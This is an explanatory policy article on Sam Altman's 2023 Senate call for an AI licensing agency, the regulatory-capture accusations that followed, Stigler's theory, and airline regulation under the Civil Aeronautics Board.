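# OpenAI's 2023 call for a federal AI licensing agency and the accusation of regulatory capture

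## What are an AI licence and regulatory capture?

An AI licence is permission that a developer must hold from a public body before building or releasing an AI model, and that the body can later withdraw. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The two became linked in a controversy in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Critics replied that such a licence would protect OpenAI from its competitors.

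OpenAI had an unusual legal form. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit (OpenAI, *Our structure*), and in March 2019 it added what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The multiple for the first round of investors was 100, so a stake of $10 million could return $1 billion, and the cap still left investors ample reason to seek profit. Microsoft, the main investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*) and invested again in 2021. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further multi-billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which did not disclose the exact amount. When Altman testified, ChatGPT had been out for just under six months, and GPT-4, the stronger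 model behind its paid version, had been out for two.

### The ladder of rules

A licence is the strictest of several rules that a government can apply to AI developers. The most useful way to compare these rules is by what each lets the government stop.

Larkfield, an invented company of sixty people, has trained a frontier model called Heron. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Larkfield wants to release Heron in June, but its own tests in April suggest Heron can guide a biology graduate through some of the steps of growing a dangerous virus.

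Under voluntary testing, a government laboratory offers to examine Heron before June, and Larkfield may decline. If Larkfield accepts and the laboratory confirms the April result, the laboratory can pass on a warning, but the government cannot stop Larkfield from releasing Heron the next morning.

A disclosure rule requires Larkfield to publish certain facts about Heron, such as which tests it ran and what they found. Larkfield can't legally hide the April result, but it can print the result on page 40 of a long document and still release Heron.

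Registration means that Larkfield must tell a public body that Heron exists, or that it plans to build Heron. Larkfield doesn't need the body's permission, and officials can't reject the form even if they dislike what it says. The duty can apply before training starts, so officials may learn of Heron a year before the public does.

Under mandatory testing, Larkfield can no longer decline to have Heron tested. The government can block the release of an untested Heron, which in practice lets it delay the release. Once the tests are over, Larkfield may release Heron however bad the results, unless another law forbids it.

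Under pre-release approval, a public body must agree before Heron is released. This is the first arrangement in which the virus result can keep Heron off the market. The decision covers only Heron, so Larkfield can still train a successor. Officials who approved Heron in June also have no built-in way to reverse the decision in December.

A licence closes both of those gaps. An agency can refuse it before Larkfield starts training, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it a year after release if Heron turns out to do something the tests missed. Withdrawal works well when Heron runs on Larkfield's own computers, where the company can switch it off, but does little when Heron is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because other people already have copies. The policy researcher Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier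 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that anyone who holds those parameters can often remove the safeguards with very little computing. An agency that cannot recall a model has a strong reason to be stricter before release, so a licensing system is likely to burden developers who give their models away the most.

A stricter rule is not always more expensive to follow. A mandatory test that takes four months of laboratory work may cost Larkfield more than a licence that an agency grants on a short form. The burden also depends on which models a rule covers. A rule can set a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, such as help to create a biological agent. Ball objects to thresholds in general because the frontier keeps moving, so a threshold that only the largest developers cross today will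 in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also miss frontier models. Many that lawmakers wrote before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which developers improve with heavy further training after the initial run, would not have covered those models. Ball would rather regulate the firm than the model, and proposes a scheme separate from the ladder, in which a developer may opt in to certification by a private body that the government oversees and in return gains protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with the model.

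### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The academic case for distrusting licences goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Few discussions of regulatory capture omit the article, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

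Stigler listed four favours that an industry might want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is often the least attractive, because a subsidy draws in new firms that then share it. Controlling entry avoids this problem, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to do it. Industries get their way because they have far more at stake than any one voter. If a rule brings an industry many millions and costs each voter a few dollars, the industry has a reason to lobby for it, but voters have no reason to find out that it exists.

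Licences are especially important in this theory because practising without one is a crime. Stigler's evidence on licensing was weaker than his claims about it. He compared the years in which American states first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, with the size of each occupation and its concentration in large cities. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". He also did not claim that the biggest firms always win. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the weaknesses of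 Stigler's article and cited its most famous line as the main example.

The deeper trouble is one of method. Stigler held that analysts should read the purpose of a law from its effects: find who gained, and you have found who wanted it. But every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss built their account around this objection. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

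- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence to prove it wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring the shift about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive or a benefit is not enough to show capture, since a firm may gain from a rule by luck, by an official's mistake, or because the rule serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases, but they accept that because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The requirement about the public interest is the hardest to meet without assuming one's own politics. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and asking whether policy has strayed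 from them. This helps much more with an agency already working under a statute than with a proposal for a new one, such as Altman's.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new system, and weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. Proof that an industry had skewed a rule in its favour would therefore not settle whether the rule should be repealed.

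### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss judge airline regulation to be the American case that comes closest to meeting the stricter test. Congress put fares and routes under federal control in 1938, and a reorganisation in 1940 gave the work to the Civil Aeronautics Board (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*). An airline needed the Board's certificate for each interstate route and its approval for each fare.

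The sixteen large "trunk" airlines already flying in 1938 kept their routes automatically, and the Board let in no new trunk airline for the next four decades. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) reports that over that time passenger traffic grew by some 14 to 16 percent a year and mergers cut the sixteen airlines to eleven. An existing airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. Continental Airlines spent eight years trying to get a route between Denver and San Diego, and finally sued. Of the hundred busiest routes in 1958, 23 had a single airline carrying at least 90 percent of the traffic, and another 57 had two airlines that together carried that much.

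The Board did not regulate flights within a single state, so economists could compare their fares with regulated ones. In the mid-1960s the cheapest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. A California airline flying the same type of aircraft charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter. In 1977 Congress's auditors at the GAO extended the comparison to the whole country. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher than less regulated airlines would have charged, costing passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Lower fares would have meant fuller planes and, on some routes, fewer flights.

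So the public paid, but it is less clear whether the airlines gained, and here the textbook account fits less well. The airlines had the protection that an industry seeks under Stigler's theory, yet Borenstein and Rose find no unusual profits. Airlines that could not compete on price spent the proceeds on extra flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane flew less than half full.

Intent is even harder to prove. Borenstein and Rose write that the industry "succeeded in establishing" protective regulation in 1938, but they also describe officials who shared the airlines' fear of "destructive competition" and wanted a strong aviation sector for national defence. The same law might well have passed without much pressure from the industry. Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the industry's role remains elusive even in this case. The Board's later history doesn't fit a fully captured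 agency either. After Senate hearings under Edward Kennedy in 1975, reform-minded chairmen of the Board began to loosen its rules, and the Board concluded that its form of regulation no longer served the public. Congress ended control of routes and fares with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, and the Board closed on the last day of 1984. Federal safety regulation of airlines continued throughout.

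### Three charges under one word

People who accuse an AI company of seeking regulatory capture may mean different things. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) first describes companies taking control of the officials who enforce the law, with the airlines and the Board as its example. It later objects to audits with fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot. These problems can occur separately, since an honest agency can enforce a rule that shuts out newcomers, and companies can control the regulator of an industry that anyone can enter.

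The entry-barrier charge is that a firm wants rules that keep competitors out. An entry barrier is a cost to newcomers that protects the firms already in the market. Economists speak of raising rivals' costs when a firm backs a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. If a licence costs $5 million a year to keep, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends half a percent of it, while a company with $10 million in revenue spends half. Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises, accepts that a safety rule may do good on balance and still favour big firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large, established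 companies can bear that expense far more easily than small innovators. One would expect an unequal burden from an honest safety rule as well as from a self-serving one, so the charge needs evidence about the terms the firm asked for and whether a cheaper rule would have protected the public equally well.

The agency-control charge concerns companies' influence over a regulator once it exists. Companies can offer its officials future jobs, threaten it with lawsuits or political trouble, or talk to it so often that it adopts their views. This influence may weaken regulation rather than create a barrier to entry. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they observe that most modern complaints are of this kind. The evidence would be an agency's appointments and decisions, but the United States had no AI licensing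 agency in May 2023, so the charge could only be a forecast.

The delay charge is that a company praises strict rules that are years away in order to put off milder ones that would bind it now. The relevant evidence is what the company asked for and when, and what it did when a bill with real obligations came up for a vote. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney used similar reasoning in 1892, when he advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the act behind the federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the public's demand for oversight and gave some protection against "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, warn that it records one interested man's prediction and doesn't prove how the commission behaved. Olney was defending a weak regulator that already existed, whereas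 a company that points to a future one need not put up with any regulator in the meantime. In a federal country, the tactic can also help a company escape state rules, because Congress can pair a promise of national rules with preemption, a federal law or order that displaces state laws on the same subject. If the state laws are displaced first and the national rules never arrive, the company is subject to neither.

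## What did Altman ask the Senate for?

Sam Altman asked the Senate to consider a licence for AI models more capable than any on the market in 2023. He made the request in written testimony, in person at a hearing on 16 May 2023, and in written answers on 22 June. Its terms changed each time. The hearing was the only time he asked for a new federal agency that could issue and revoke licences.

The hearing ran for almost three hours before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Senators of both parties regretted that Congress had done so little about social media.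 Senator Richard Durbin marveled that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before, according to O'Brien's *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023). VentureBeat's *In Senate testimony, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agrees with calls* contrasted his reception with the grilling that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook received in the late 2010s. Few senators pressed for detail, so much of what people later called Altman's proposal consists of him answering "yes" to leading questions.

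### Licensing "or" registration

The written testimony is the best guide to what OpenAI wanted before any senator prompted it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Congress could have followed this advice by requiring registration alone, though only a licence would let the government stop a model.

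Altman also asked that companies test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He wanted the government to bring together experts and organisations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date, because fixed rules would soon fall behind the technology. He said governments should also work out how to apply licensing across borders. He called for "incentives for full compliance" but did not say what these would be. He named no new American agency. The only federal body whose work he singled out was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had written a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

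OpenAI's website dates this testimony 22 June, the date of the later written answers. The testimony's footnotes cite web pages that OpenAI consulted on 14 and 15 May, so the text evidently dates from the hearing.

In his spoken opening, Altman suggested that the government "might consider" a combination of "licensing and testing requirements". The written version had said "should" instead of "might" and had included registration. Neither difference supports much of a conclusion, because he was condensing a long document into a few minutes. The written version also called for testing, one sentence before it mentioned licences.

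### Where the agency came from

The idea of an agency came up at the hearing when Durbin asked Marcus, not Altman, which existing agency could deal with the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus replied that several could deal with parts of them, but that the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" working on AI full time. He also wanted an international agency. Altman then volunteered his support for the international agency. He said the United States should act first, but that only something global would be effective. He cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. He thought American influence over the supply of chips and over the leading AI companies made the idea more workable than it sounded.

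Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked Altman directly about a domestic agency. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed and added, "We've been calling for this." He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. When Graham suggested that the agency should be able to take a licence away, Altman said it clearly should.

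John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got much more out of him with an open question. He told the witnesses to imagine that they ruled the country for a day and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman named three:

- a new agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", can withdraw the licence, and enforces safety standards;
- a set of safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers;
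- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

This scheme is stricter than mandatory testing alone, because failing a test would keep a model off the market and the agency could still withdraw the licence after release. Altman later told Hawley that a model should have to meet safety standards even before training.

Marcus, answering the same question, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, a monitoring agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Despite their similarities, the two plans would have covered different models. Marcus worried about any system that a company releases to 100 million people without outside review, which could include a popular chatbot of 2023. Altman proposed licenses only for models more capable than the products OpenAI was already selling.

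It matters who first proposed the agency because a charge of regulatory capture needs evidence of what the industry intended. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman urges AI regulation in US Senate hearing*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, noted that Altman was echoing Marcus, and the transcript confirms this. But Altman himself had asked for licensing, in writing, before anyone raised it with him. His support for the agency was also more than politeness towards Graham, since he put it first when Kennedy left him free to choose.

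Five weeks later, Altman answered further questions from Kennedy and again left out the agency. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. Altman did not say who would grant the licence or whether anyone could withdraw it.

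| Statement | What developers would face | New US agency | Withdrawal of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony for the hearing | Licensing or registration, with testing before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Spoken opening, 16 May | Licensing and testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Answers to Graham and Kennedy, 16 May | Licensing, tests a model must pass, independent audits | Yes | Yes |
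| Written answers, 22 June | Registration, disclosure and licensing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The June answers' silence about who would enforce the rules is weak evidence of a retreat, because Kennedy's written question asked what Congress should consider, not who should enforce it, and a licence implies that some authority grants it. Altman's reply about tests is more revealing. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests a model must pass before release. Altman sent OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4 and described how the company made its own release decisions. An internal safety board reviewed models that were likely to have significantly new abilities. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of harmful requests, and sometimes it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged". Altman called this a snapshot of a changing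 process and wrote that standard tests for dangerous capabilities were still a subject of research. So in June 2023 the second part of his plan had no list of tests and no pass marks that a regulator could have enforced.

### Which models would need a licence?

Altman wanted licences for more capable future models, not for ChatGPT as it then was, though his "yes" to Graham's question about "these tools you're creating" could suggest otherwise. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to deal with everything AI might produce. Altman replied that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and he did not know how long that would take.

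If GPT-4 needed no licence, a start-up that built an equally good model would not need one either, so the licence could not have shielded OpenAI's existing product from direct competition. It might still have protected the companies that got the first licences for the next generation of models. The limit is more consistent with the charge of delay, because OpenAI would not have needed a licence for some time. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

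But Altman also accepted rules for existing models. He agreed with Blumenthal that companies should publish test results and that independent audits of them were "very important". He told Hirono that people should have to label AI-generated images, and told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that users should be able to keep their data out of training. These were brief replies to senators' questions, and he offered no bill text for any of them, but they show that he was not asking Congress to wait for AGI before acting.

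Ossoff was also the only senator who seriously tried to find out which models would need a licence. He said any law would have to define what it regulated, and he asked Altman for a definition. Altman answered that the easiest way was a compute threshold, which would have to change over time and might go down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. Suppose that a threshold of 10^26 operations is just low enough to cover every model able to help someone design a virus. If a new method then needs only a tenth of the computing, a developer can build the same model with 10^25 operations and without a licence. The government would have to lower the threshold to cover that model, which might also bring in smaller firms with harmless models.

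Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He wanted to send examples later, but when Ossoff pressed him, he suggested two: a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs", and one that could help create new biological agents.

The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with the answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus then cited an early study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If any influence on beliefs is enough, the models of 2023 already met the threshold. Altman was speaking off the cuff, as he said, but his example shows that a capability threshold must specify a measurable level as well as the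 capability.

Altman asked for a licence covering both development and release. A company can estimate the computing for a training run before it begins, but nobody can fully test what a model can do until it exists. A licence to develop would therefore need a compute threshold or some forecast of capability, even if a capability threshold worked better for release. Altman did not address this in his written answers. He described the models that would need a licence as likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", and conceded that how to define them "precisely" was an open question.

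### Competition and capture in the hearing room

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China or another country overtook them, and it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He said start-ups and open-source developers should have room to work but would still need to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm.

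Marcus spoke next and called regulatory capture "the other obvious peril". He described a government that appears to act while nothing really happens, except that the burden of regulation keeps "the little players" out. In *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Bjarnason (2023) shared an article that reported a similar fear of "industry capture" among experts and industry figures. Only Marcus uses the term "regulatory capture" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, although Altman had just described the barrier to entry that critics usually mean by it.

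Altman's warning counts somewhat in his favour, since a company that hoped to profit from a barrier would have little reason to point it out. But naming a danger and leaving Congress to avoid it takes little effort. The exemption he described would also not have protected every small company. Larkfield, the invented sixty-person firm with a frontier model, would need a licence for its next such model if that model crossed the capability threshold, because the threshold would apply regardless of a developer's size. The June answers listed the burden on smaller firms among the problems still to solve.

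Senators saw the same risk. According to Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), several liked the idea of licences for high-risk AI so long as the rules did not restrict open-source models or small businesses. Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys" get bigger, and cited airlines as an example of consolidation reducing competition.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the concentration of power. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer developers to watch. Near the end he called for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", which GeekWire made the headline of its report, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).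 He also told Booker that OpenAI was already democratising AI by letting other businesses pay to build products on its models. This would spread the use of AI widely, but it makes those businesses OpenAI's customers and does little for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier. Altman did, however, also praise start-ups that were building their own models.

Hawley objected that the industry could take control of the agency once it opened. Agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", he said, calling this the American experience of the past hundred years. He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the developer, including through class actions. Altman thought that people could already sue OpenAI, but he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade and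 that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for licensing if the fear is a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

In June Altman argued that developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users should each be liable for the choices they control. A court might ask whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had bypassed them. He warned that very strict liability would push companies to censor their models, while very loose liability would let them profit at society's expense.

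Montgomery, of IBM, opposed an agency most clearly. She wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology itself, she replied, "I don't think so." She argued that existing regulators could act at once, while a debate over a new agency might slow them down, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." Her opposition had softened by the end of the hearing, but two established companies had still given Congress conflicting advice, so it is hard to describe the licence as something "the industry" wanted.

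Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned enough to pay for health insurance. This bears on his personal interest more than the company's, since OpenAI had investors and a strong commercial position to protect. Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft that same morning, said he believed Altman's fears were sincere. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus still recalled the hearing warmly but wrote that Altman had since reversed his position. By then Altman had told another group of senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

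### The international version

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a more ambitious plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA to oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers released them. They said it should focus on risks to human survival and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

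The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grew each year. Such a limit would restrain OpenAI as well as its competitors. It could also make it harder for companies that were behind to overtake the leaders, depending on whether it applied to the frontier as a whole or to each company's own progress, which the founders did not specify in their post.

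Companies could first voluntarily adopt parts of what the international authority might one day require. Individual countries could then implement those parts, and the authority itself would come later. This order was practical, because no such authority existed and treaties take years. It also meant that the founders asked for nothing binding at the start.

Altman and his co-founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies. The exemption is consistent with what Altman had told Hirono about licences, but it is harder to reconcile with his welcoming independent audits of current models in his reply to Blumenthal in the Senate less than a week earlier. The co-founders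 may have meant to exempt these models only from the heavy audits of an international inspectorate, but they did not make that distinction.

### What the proposal left open

The largest gap was the threshold for needing a licence. Altman gave no number of operations and no level of performance on any test, so nobody could have worked out which companies would need a licence or when. He also left unclear what would be licensed. To Kennedy he spoke of licensing an "effort", and in his testimony of requirements for "models". The June answers compared AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but these industries are regulated in different ways. A bank needs a licence to operate, whereas a drug company needs approval for each new medicine. Air travel is an especially awkward comparison because American airlines have long needed safety approval, which few people object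 to, but once also needed route certificates from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept competitors out. Altman presumably had safety in mind, but an AI licence could come to serve either purpose.

Altman did not estimate the fees, staff time or months of waiting that licensing would involve, so it is impossible to check whether it would spare small companies, as he wished. A two-week review would trouble few developers, but a year's wait might put a start-up out of business if it had already spent its money on training.

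Altman also did not say who would run the agency. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman answered that he loved his current job. At Kennedy's invitation, he offered to send names of other people who could do it. The agency would need people who understood frontier models, and many of them worked for the companies it would regulate. But people who fear regulatory capture worry about an industry suggesting its own regulators. Blumenthal warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them".

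Withdrawing a license would have affected developers unequally. Altman wrote that OpenAI kept the trained parameters of its most powerful models within the company and its partner Microsoft, so the government could make it switch a model off. He wanted to protect open-source work below the threshold, but he did not explain how an open-weight model above it could satisfy such an agency, since nobody can recall the copies.

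Altman did not ask Congress to preempt state laws in his testimony, at the hearing or in the June answers, though Marcus mentioned the trouble that different rules in Missouri and California could cause.

He also said nothing about appeals. Any agency that can shut down a company's main product needs rules on what it must prove, how quickly it must decide, and whether the product stays on sale in the meantime. An AI model would be long out of date after a wait like the eight years Continental Airlines spent on one route.

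## Why did critics call it regulatory capture, and does the argument hold?

Most people who accused OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture in 2023 and 2024 meant that a licence would shut out its competitors. Others feared that a licence would look strict but change little, or that it would come too late to matter. Whether a licence would have protected OpenAI depends on its price, which models needed one, and how long developers had to wait for it. Altman specified none of these. The accusation is most convincing for open-weight models, because their developers could not meet some likely licence conditions however much they spent.

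### Competitors shut out

Critics made the accusation within days of the hearing. Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, worried in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* that OpenAI and Google could use new rules to slow down emerging competitors that lacked the money and lawyers to comply. Vice also reported that an OpenAI research scientist had proposed a federal AI agency, the Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security, in April 2023, a month before the hearing. Altman endorsed an agency in the Senate only after Marcus had brought one up, but the idea was evidently not new to OpenAI, though one employee's proposal is weak evidence of what the company as a whole intended.

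Founders of smaller AI companies were blunter. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel AI, accepted that AI carried serious risks, but in AIwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) he called the argument for regulation "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". Emad Mostaque of Stability AI told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, a video game company, made the same comparison, but he was defending free expression, so his objection would apply equally to a licence that OpenAI opposed. Florian Douetteau of Dataiku, which makes machine-learning software, disagreed with the other founders and thought licensing was the right approach if it could keep pace with the technology.

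The investor Bill Gurley made the accusation at a conference in September 2023, where he got the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Mollman (2023) reports in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* that Gurley quoted Stigler's best-known line and showed a headline about Altman's testimony. His main example was Tropos Networks, a company his firm had invested in, whose equipment could have provided free wi-fi across city centres. He said that Verizon and Comcast had lobbied Pennsylvania's legislature for laws to protect themselves from it. The example illustrates well how an established company can use a legislature, but it is not evidence about OpenAI. Mollman also quotes another investor, Marc Andreessen, who warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and notes that venture capitalists may profit if start-ups can challenge the leaders.

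In an article on the economics website Econlib, start-up founder Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, a research intern at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the charge in economic terms. They argued that OpenAI could protect its profits either by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce the number of competitors. This establishes a motive, but they offered little evidence that OpenAI acted on it beyond Altman's private meetings with politicians and the vagueness of his warnings.

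In June 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would run on the same few models and share their security flaws. A job applicant might be turned down everywhere because every employer used the same system. Those companies would also gain great influence over what chatbots may say, and could dismiss critics in policy debates as uninformed outsiders.

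Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that governments could enforce a licence, because training was becoming so cheap. Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time, took 384 graphics processors 60 days to train, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they cite, $1.44 to $4.10 per processor-hour, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They put the actual cost at under $1 million because large customers get discounts.

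These two complaints seem to conflict, since a rule that nobody can enforce does not keep anybody out. They are compatible if honest companies obey the rule and malicious ones ignore it, in which case the licence reduces competition and adds little safety. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, though they thought it would gain a few years at most. Those years might still be well worth having to someone who expects the first dangerous models to arrive before anyone has a defence against them.

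Two of the best-known AI researchers made the charge in October 2023. Andrew Ng, also an entrepreneur, told an Australian newspaper that licensing AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes a post in which Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

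LeCun had given the Financial Times a somewhat different explanation that month. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed a "superiority complex" that made the leading companies think only they could develop AI safely. This explanation has different implications, because people who honestly believe that nobody else is trustworthy may ask for a rule that excludes everybody else without faking their fear.

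Several of these accusers had something to gain. Meta was giving its models away, Hugging Face hosted such models, and Andreessen and Gurley invested in start-ups. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of capture charges that seem to serve the accuser's own company, citing statements by Andreessen, Delangue and LeCun among their examples. But an argument can be right even if the person making it stands to profit, and that applies to the charge of capture as well as to Altman's argument for a licence.

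### Weak oversight and late oversight

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried that a licence might be too easy to get, which was almost the opposite of the founders' concern. She told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies point to their licence and carry on as before without facing real liability when their systems go wrong. Riedl, who shared some of this concern, warned against believing that only AI companies know enough to draft and enforce the law, because they could then choose what they were accountable for and how to measure it.

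A licence could be a formality for OpenAI and a burden for a start-up if the conditions consisted mostly of paperwork that OpenAI already produced, though it could hardly be both for the same company. Marcus had described this combination at the hearing.

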